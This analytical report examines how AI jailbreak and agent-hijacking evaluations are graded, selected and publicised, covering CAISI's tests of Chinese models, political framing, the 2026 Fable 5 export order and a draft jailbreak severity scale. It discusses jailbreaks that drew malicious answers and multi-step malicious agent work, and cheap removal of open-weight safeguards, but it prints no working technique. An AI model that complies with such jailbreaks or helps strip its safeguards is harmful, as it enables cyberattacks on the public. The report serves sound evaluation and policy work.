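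| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every scoring rule, so the evidence that it resisted these attacks best is fairly strong. The order of the other two models depends on the rule. Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacker model, which makes its comparison with the others less certain.

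Judging the flagged answers again can remove false successes but can't recover real ones that the first grader missed. The share of flagged answers confirmed as successes also depends on the first grader. Franco used a different first grader for the tree search against Fable 5.1, and 93.8% of the flagged answers were confirmed.

Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1 but did not have people check the results at scale. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark. Many of these then supplied what the attacker wanted, for example by listing manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A grader that reads only the opening would count such answers as refusals. Tone can sway even graders that read the whole answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders'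 preferences by up to 98%.

### Graders that favour their own family

A model grader may also be biased toward its own answers or those of its developer's other models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found that GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not.

Estimates of how much a model favours its own answers have to separate favouritism from quality, since a strong model may prefer its answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that simple score differences mix favouritism with quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addressed this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer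 slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names would do little to prevent it.

The evidence from safety tests is weaker. *CAREBench* used leading models to grade answers, including their own, and found no strong sign that they were lenient towards their own families. In a jailbreak test, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. A grader that favours its own family's style might judge a borderline answer acceptable, which would lower the attack success rate, or judge it more complete and helpful, which would raise the rate if success means full compliance.

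Testers can avoid the problem by choosing graders from companies whose models aren't in the comparison. Franco did this by using five judges, none of them from Anthropic. But an independent grader can still be inaccurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least stable of the three graders in *CAREBench* and agreed least with people, so a tester who chose it as a neutral judge between OpenAI and Z.ai might only replace one source of error with another.

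UK AISI has published a method for measuring such biases, *Skewed Score*. It fits a statistical model in which each score depends on what the test is meant to measure and on the grader, including whether the grader is a person or a machine. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports no comparison between its graders and people. It also doesn't name the graders, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models helped judge their own developers' products against Z.ai's.

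## Political pressure on what is tested and how it is reported

Officials can influence a comparison of AI models without changing any scores. They can decide which models an institute tests, which results it publishes, and which reference models and metrics it uses. They can also announce the findings in stronger words than the testers used.

### The order to evaluate Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI's tasks also include assessing US systems, but NIST mentions publishing evaluations only of the Chinese models.

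CAISI has done what the plan asked. All five of its evaluations from September 2025 to July 2026 assessed Chinese models and used US models only for comparison. On 17 September 2026 it published another evaluation, of the hacking abilities of Z.ai's newer model GLM-5.3. Anthropic staff mention this evaluation in their study of the same model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

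Political direction over what is tested does not by itself bias the measurements. If a mayor sends the health inspector only to Italian restaurants, the inspector can still measure their fridge temperatures correctly. But residents who read the reports may conclude that Italian restaurants have the warmest fridges in town, even though no other restaurants were inspected.

Publishing only some test results can give a false impression of AI models even if every report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests ten US and ten Chinese models and finds a serious weakness in six from each country. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public reads about six weak Chinese models and no weak US ones.

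The order has a reasonable justification. Chinese developers publish very few safety results for models that many Americans use, so the public learns more from a government test of one of these models than from another test of a model with a long system card. The argument is weaker for hijacking, because some US developers also publish little about it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has recommended faster assessments, with the Commerce Department publishing a national security assessment that covers jailbreaks and agent hijacking within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release. The proposal appears in a Chinese translation of the CNAS report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

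A short deadline would favour lists of public attacks over adaptive attacks, which take longer to develop. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out within a week but included no jailbreak or hijacking tests.

Congress may also pass a law that makes the publicity one-sided. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Some of those risks, such as the ease of training away a model's refusals, are the same for open models from either country.

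### Results that stay private

CAISI tests US models too, mostly under voluntary agreements, but the public learns much less about the results. OpenAI, not CAISI, published the details of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so it could present them together with the repair. The government announced DeepSeek's weaknesses in a press release with "Shortcomings and Risks" in its headline.

Institutes have a security reason to report flaws in closed and open-weight models differently. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and withholding it gives the developer of a closed model time to fix it. Withholding a flaw in an open-weight model protects fewer users, because a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. But this reason applies mainly to the details of an attack. An institute could publish an attack success rate for a US model without explaining how the attack works, especially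 after the developer has fixed the flaw.

Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't name companies in its headline comparison either. The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that "protection still varies across companies". Buyers can't tell from this which company to choose, even though it shows that the choice matters.

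The release also presents the results in a flattering way. UK AISI's experts needed more time to find a universal jailbreak for the newer system than for the older one. Officials called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" and wrote that "huge strides are being made", but did not mention that the experts had used a publicly known attack on the older system. The experts defeated every safeguard they tried, so the same tests could have supported an unfavourable headline.

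In the release, officials wrote that the institute's report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk, and that it was not meant to make policy recommendations.

Both institutes have a reason to be lenient with the developers they depend on. OpenAI or Anthropic could respond to a damaging public comparison by withdrawing early access to models or no longer supplying versions with reduced safeguards. Z.ai and DeepSeek have much less leverage because CAISI can download their models without permission. CAISI therefore risks less by publishing a bad result for a Chinese model than for a US one.

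An incentive does not prove that anyone acted on it. Developers also benefit from the arrangement because government experts find flaws for them, so they might not leave over one bad result. The US government does not always spare US companies either, as Anthropic found with the June 2026 export order on Fable 5.

Choosing which results to publish after seeing them would be more harmful than choosing in advance what to test. Suppose a US model and a Chinese model each comply with 10% of harmful requests in the long run, and an institute repeatedly tests both on 30 independent requests. By chance, the Chinese model will score at least ten percentage points worse in about one test in seven. If the institute published only those tests, every publication would show a sizeable gap between equally safe models.

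CAISI's published work shows no sign of political pressure on what it tests or reports, but outsiders would need a record of every test to rule it out. Its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro included no hijacking or jailbreak results, which could mean that CAISI did not run those tests or that it kept the results private. Some security results for DeepSeek V4 appeared two months later, in the assessment of GLM-5.2.

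### Reference models and metrics

How safe a Chinese model looks can depend on which US models it is compared with. In Gray Swan's hijacking competition, 4.8% of attempts against Moonshot's Kimi K2 succeeded. The table compares that rate with those of two US models.

| US reference | Rate for the reference | Kimi K2's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 9.6 times as high |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 0.56 times as high |
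| Average of the two | 4.5% | 1.07 times as high |

An official could use the same data to warn against Kimi K2, to recommend it over a US product or to report no real difference. CAISI may have chosen only OpenAI and Anthropic models for innocent reasons, since those two companies make some of the most capable models and were the first to sign testing agreements. But leaving out Google probably made US models look more secure.

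NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation compared DeepSeek V3.1's performance with that of the best US model, but compared its cost with that of the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a customer who buys GPT-5 for its performance pays more than GPT-5-mini's price.

CAISI was equally fair to DeepSeek, using its most capable model to compare performance and its most secure one to compare security. However, NIST opened its announcement by stating that DeepSeek's models lag in "performance, cost, security and adoption", which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that a single US product beat them on everything.

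The choice of benchmarks can change the result of a comparison. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind US models by about four times as long as DeepSeek's own results implied. The two estimates used different benchmarks, so the gap could arise without anyone falsifying a score. CAISI is unlikely to have chosen its benchmarks to make DeepSeek look worse, because it had committed to them in advance.

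### "American AI dominates"

In NIST's announcement of 30 September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the DeepSeek evaluation. His statement comes before the findings, so many readers will have seen it first. The table compares the statement's main claims with CAISI's findings.

| Lutnick's claim | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|
| "American AI dominates" | The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark |
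| DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber, where the gap was largest |
| "Relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" | Models from one Chinese company were much easier to hijack and jailbreak than models from two US companies |

The first claim is boastful, but it describes the performance results fairly if "American AI" means the models CAISI tested. Whether a 20% lead counts as "far" is a matter of judgment. The third claim has much less support, because the only foreign models CAISI tested came from one Chinese developer.

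On the same page, NIST wrote more cautiously that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to application developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick dropped the "may" and extended the warning from DeepSeek to all foreign AI. He also promised that his department would ensure continued US leadership in AI, so the official announcing the comparison had a declared interest in its outcome.

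Others generalised similarly. Axios quoted Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, who took the evaluation as confirmation that "PRC models are easier to subvert". Nine months later CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, so Chinese models differ in how easily they can be hijacked.

### What counts in CAISI's favour

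CAISI has published results that don't suit a campaign against Chinese AI. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than the closest US model, and its results on GLM-5.2's security were partly favourable. An institute that only wanted to frighten buyers would have little reason to publish these findings.

The 2026 assessment also discloses much of its method. Its appendix describes how CAISI accessed each model, so readers can see that CAISI tested US models with extra safeguards and Chinese models without them. It omits some details, such as the names of the graders and the number of biology questions, but critics can check far more in it than in Lutnick's statement.

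Political framing can't explain the large gap in the 2025 jailbreak test, since every US reference model did far better than R1-0528. The case for political influence is stronger for the choice of what to test and for the announcements than for the measurements.

### Chinese responses

Some Chinese commentators responded by citing GLM-5.2 as a counterexample. Hugging Face had used the Chinese model to analyse the OpenAI model's break-in after US models refused to help. Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China's state television, noted the irony in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, since Washington had spent months portraying Chinese open models as a security threat.

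*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reported Chinese experts' complaint that some Western countries have a deep-seated bias against Chinese open-source models.

The incident is good evidence that GLM-5.2 can be useful to defenders, but it doesn't contradict CAISI's security results, because defenders and attackers can want the same behaviour from a model. GLM-5.2 analysed malicious code that US models refused to analyse. It also never refused CAISI's exploit tasks, and CAISI counted that as a weakness.

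Wei's headline also overstates the model's role by saying it stopped the attack, whereas Hall reported that Hugging Face used the model to investigate.

The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated the CNAS report. In the preface on Huxiu, its editors called the report a product of confrontational thinking and argued that American hawks use supposed security threats to lobby for the suppression of China. They may be right about some people's motives. That would be a good reason to check the measurements, but it would not show that any of them was wrong.

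### From test results to Congress

Legislators began using the DeepSeek evaluation as soon as it appeared. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. A jailbreak rate is weak evidence for that bill, since civil servants who use a chatbot for ordinary work have no reason to jailbreak it. The hijacking results are more relevant, but only for officials who use DeepSeek's models as agents.

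In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into US companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes their letter to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They wrote that "federal testing" had found that leading Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives at rates "far exceeding" those of comparable US systems.

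The quoted passage probably refers to CAISI's tests, but it omits the models, dates and rates. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 was only two or three percentage points worse than US models in English, though the gap was larger in Chinese. The phrase "far exceeding" is defensible for the Chinese answers, but few US customers will use a model in Chinese.

The chairmen were more measured in their July letter to DoorDash. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they recognised that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and easier customisation. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive and high-risk uses.

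The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), dated 20 November, had a much less measured headline, which said that China "is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted" to its models.

In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. They also cite a stronger claim from "an American frontier AI developer", that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The developer is almost certainly Anthropic, whose staff published that result on 29 September. Because the foreword doesn't name the developer, readers can't see that one of Z.ai's competitors supplied the evidence.

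That passage omits two of Anthropic's own qualifications. Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3's abilities could also help defenders, and they specified that their attacks had failed against *safeguarded* Claude models, while simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. If they ran GLM-5.3 without added filters, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, their comparison has the same asymmetry as CAISI's.

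The chairmen added that people can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), whose author read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, gives an estimate of $4,400 for reducing the refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. So the unmodified GLM-5.3 apparently refused nearly all of those requests, although Fasano and colleagues had described it as lacking "meaningful safeguards". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model may refuse plain requests and still comply under simple attacks, but a reader who sees only one will be misled.

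Open weights make safeguards easy to remove, as the chairmen acknowledge, and this has little to do with China. Anyone can retrain OpenAI's gpt-oss to remove its safeguards too. The committees nevertheless recommend an American open-weight initiative, whose models would have the same weakness. They need a different argument for preferring American open models, such as the Chinese government's influence over developers.

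Other recommendations reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and evaluating them systematically. These two proposals are hard to reconcile, because a ban based on country of origin would exclude a Chinese model even if it resisted attacks better than every US model, unless an agency obtained a waiver. Country of origin is also a poor indicator of how an operator deploys a model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model".

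The heading of the report's fifth finding adds that the security properties of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This warning is fair, but it also applies to US models. In Neo Research's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test more often than either Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. If officials apply the warning only to Chinese models, they will count bad results against those models without giving them credit for good ones.

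### The agencies' advisory

The House committees also relied on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The agencies accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of using proxies and shared subscriptions to collect billions of tokens from US models.

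This is an accusation about how the developers obtained training data. The agencies' summary contains no jailbreak or hijacking rates, so the advisory does not independently confirm CAISI's security comparisons.

The advisory's account of which models were involved is also inconsistent as written. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, after the stated period and months after DeepSeek released the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have the dates wrong.

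The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to Bot Mutiny, the House report repeats the "likely" in its findings. In the foreword, however, the chairmen dropped it and accused the government itself rather than the companies, writing that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

The Department of Homeland Security then banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The timing doesn't show that CAISI's tests led to the ban. A government can have other reasons to exclude a foreign supplier, including concerns about data and espionage that attack success rates don't measure.

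### Reversing the countries

A reader can test for political influence by asking whether the same result would have been published with the countries reversed. Suppose a common jailbreak had worked on 94% of requests to GPT-5 and 8% of requests to DeepSeek's models. The US Commerce Secretary would almost certainly not have announced that Chinese AI dominates. CAISI would probably have taken the result to OpenAI first, as it did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and the public might have heard about it only after the problem was fixed.

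Some published results are unfavourable to US companies. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its US counterpart. Dziemian and colleagues, who analysed the Gray Swan competition with CAISI's help, named Google's Gemini as the model that attackers hijacked most often. Officials responded differently to the Gemini result, and the Commerce Secretary issued no warning about the model alongside it.

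The test also works on incidents. In their foreword, Garbarino and Moolenaar present break-ins at South Korean banks as an early warning about Chinese AI, because the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool with a DeepSeek model. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its models for a largely autonomous cyberattack. The Homeland Security Committee questioned Anthropic and held a hearing, but the chairmen blamed the attackers' origin rather than the model's and did not conclude that companies should avoid American models.

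A result that fails the test may still be correct. DeepSeek's 94% rate would be just as accurate if CAISI had found the same rate for a US model and kept it private. But the lack of a government warning about a US model is not evidence that the model passed.

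## The Fable 5 export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of one of them, Claude Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model. The order affected one company, but whether it made sense depended on how Fable 5 compared with other companies' models.

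Fable 5 and the second model, Mythos 5, share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse of that ability. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend their own software.

### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic gave its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended. Most of what we know about the government's side comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters, mainly in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls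 to Advanced AI Models* (2026) covers the legal details.

| Date | Event | Who gave this account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak | Anonymous sources familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Anonymous official, in Axios |
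| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Anonymous Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Anthropic for the time, Mayer Brown for the signature |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Customers lose access to Fable 5 | Axios; Anthropic announced the withdrawal of both models |
| After 12 June | Officials insist on safeguards that nobody can bypass | Unnamed press accounts, in Herrera and Nolan |
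| 26 June | Lutnick exempts "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5 | Lutnick's second letter, in Mayer Brown |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic and Lutnick |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was based partly on a rule about the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, so Lutnick did not have to show that Fable 5 was easier to jailbreak than its competitors. Mayer Brown described a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds as unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to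 have the order set aside.

The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded to the first warnings. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Sacks also accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

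One anonymous official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other anonymous officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort and that Bessent had warned Amodei he was making a bad decision (as relayed by Fortune, 2026).

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected. The source also said that officials gave no details of the threat when they set the 90-minute deadline. These accounts are compatible, since officials may have spent hours asking for a withdrawal without explaining what they thought an attacker could do.

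The reported demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass is the least certain item in the table, because Herrera and Nolan took it from other press reports and named no official who made it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued that nobody may be able to meet such a demand, and Anthropic suspects the same. Herrera and Nolan reported that many AI security experts say every current model can be jailbroken in some way, so a government that applied this standard consistently would have to remove every leading model from the market.

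In the end the government accepted less and lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gave no rate for repeated attempts. If 1% of independent attempts got through, an attacker who made 70 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said that whatever gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, but Anthropic did not publish how many.

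A jailbreak of Fable 5 can't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. The partners using Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards, so they had much less need of a jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gives another reason, from one person familiar with the matter: the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan also cited a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If these anonymous accounts are right, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order.

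### CAISI's part

CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but its known role is small. It already had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but it does not name CAISI.

Amazon and at least five other companies warned officials in calls on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention CAISI in their accounts of the decision, so these accounts don't show whether it tried to reproduce Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick signed the order.

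On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic trained the new classifier after the order, so CAISI must have tested it between 12 and 30 June, but it could have tested the old safeguards at any time. This is Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, which Anthropic had a strong interest in quoting. The report includes no attack success rate, number of attempts or comparison with another company's model.

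CAISI may have more influence over the next case. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cited a Financial Times report that CAISI and the NSA would play a crucial role in setting and monitoring standards for model releases.

### What the jailbreak added

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had gained nothing by getting past a safeguard, though it did not deny that they had done so. On 12 June it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said that other public models found the same flaws without a bypass.

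By 30 June, wider testing by Anthropic had shown that its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

An attack success rate would not capture this. Fable 5 counts as jailbroken because a user got around its block on the request. A model that never blocks the request can't be jailbroken on it, even though the user gets the same answer. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A wider margin creates more blocks that attackers can bypass, so the stricter developer can end up with more reported jailbreaks.

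For this reason, we need to know what the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. Suppose an attacker can complete some task with probability b using the best tool available. A jailbreak of a new model works with probability α, and the jailbroken model then completes the task with probability q. If the jailbreak fails, the attacker goes back to the old tool. The attacker's chance of success is now αq + (1 − α)b, so the new model has added

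αq + (1 − α)b − b = α(q − b).

If a jailbreak works 90% of the time on one model and 10% of the time on another, attack success rate alone would make the second model look nine times safer. But if the first model is no better than existing tools, q equals b and it adds nothing. If the second completes the task 70% of the time, compared with 20% for existing tools, it adds five percentage points.

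In these terms, Anthropic claimed that q was no higher than b for the tasks in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of line with the findings. Her opinion is useful but not fully independent, because Anthropic chose to show her the report.

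After its tests, Anthropic wrote that other models "could" find the flaws, but it did not say how often they did or how many attempts they had. If Fable 5 found a flaw in nine runs out of ten and Kimi K2.7 found it in one run out of fifty, both could find it, but Fable 5 would save an attacker a lot of work.

Its description of the report also changed. The first statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and the second added the exploit code. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development. So at least one of Amazon's results seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, although the exploit code is unlikely to be dangerous, since Haiku 4.5 can write it too.

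### The case for acting first

The government could accept all of Anthropic's results and still defend the order. Amazon's report shows only what its researchers obtained from the code they looked at, which is a lower limit on what the technique could unlock. Someone who gave Fable 5 more important code, with flaws that other public models can't find, might get a far more valuable answer from the same request. On those tasks, q could be well above b.

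An anonymous official made a version of this argument to Axios, saying the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Both sides therefore cared about added capability, but Anthropic measured it by the answers in Amazon's report, while the official measured it by everything the model could do without its safeguards.

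UK AISI's results support this argument more than Amazon's. On the day of the release, its red team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that his team had developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, the jailbreak sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent. SiliconANGLE's article and later accounts point to Amazon as the trigger for the order, although SiliconANGLE itself guessed that it was AISI's jailbreak. Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since Davies claimed only substantial progress towards one.

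Waiting for a full comparison also has a cost. Let p be the probability that a jailbreak unlocks abilities attackers can't get elsewhere, H the expected harm per day if it does, and C the cost per day of withdrawing the model. Withdrawing it while testers investigate is worthwhile if

pH > C.

Officials don't have to prove that a jailbreak is dangerous before they ask for a short pause. If the jailbreak would do a hundred times as much harm as withdrawing the model, a probability of just over 1% is enough to justify withdrawal. One official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A delay can be useful for that purpose regardless of the result of any later comparison.

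This argument supports a short pause better than the order Lutnick issued. C was large. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had the model, and the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain lost access overnight. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could still use the other models Anthropic had named.

A rough comparison did not take long either. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had checked the report's findings against GPT-5.5 and other models, though it had probably seen the report before that day, since Amazon had notified it first. Government testers could have repeated that check within a day or so. The test that could have settled the dispute, whether the technique works on harder code, would have taken longer.

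Neither side has published such a test. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it described only tests on the flaws in Amazon's report. The government published no evidence that the technique did more. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak that Amazon found, and officials had reason to worry about what else the same technique might expose. That worry would justify asking for a pause of a few days, but it only weakly supports controls that lasted 18 days.

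### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale is explicitly modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

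The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes.

*Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and other public models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

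*Breadth* measures how many different targets or kinds of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

*Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. In Anthropic's June outline, a jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second attempt and low if it needs many retries. The scale therefore partly accounts for attack effort, which an attack success rate alone leaves out.

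*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A published technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets 0.

The scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Adding makes sense if each extra point represents multiplying the risk, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers. Adding also lets a jailbreak with a small capability gain reach a high total if it scores high on the other axes.

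The scorer may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output dangerous enough to warrant a response on its own, a weakness that the developer can't fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when by assumption no other tool could, Anthropic would score the jailbreak as severe. If a jailbroken model found it today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. The scores differ only because the *baseline*, the set of tools that attackers already have, has changed.

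A CJS score therefore needs a date, and the baseline can change quickly. Fasano and colleagues published their GLM-5.3 results in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to build complete exploits on its own. A jailbreak that gave attackers this ability would have been a large gain in April but a much smaller one by October, when they could download GLM-5.3.

Because the baseline moves, jailbreaks of other companies' models rank as less severe on this scale whenever one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards. A series of releases could add a great deal of danger overall even if each added little to the one before. The scale is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak, but it would not show the overall increase in danger.

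The scale would also not have settled the dispute over Amazon's report. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was zero, so the jailbreak would score CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. An official who believed the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities would have given it a high score. With the draft, both sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about one axis, capability gain, and needed to test it.

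The scale rates individual jailbreaks rather than a model's overall security. A company with ten reported jailbreaks at CJS-1 may have a less secure model than a company with two, or it may have invited more people to look for them. Anthropic has opened a programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable 5, which should increase the number reported to it. The draft also covers only cyber misuse, so it has no score for a biology jailbreak.

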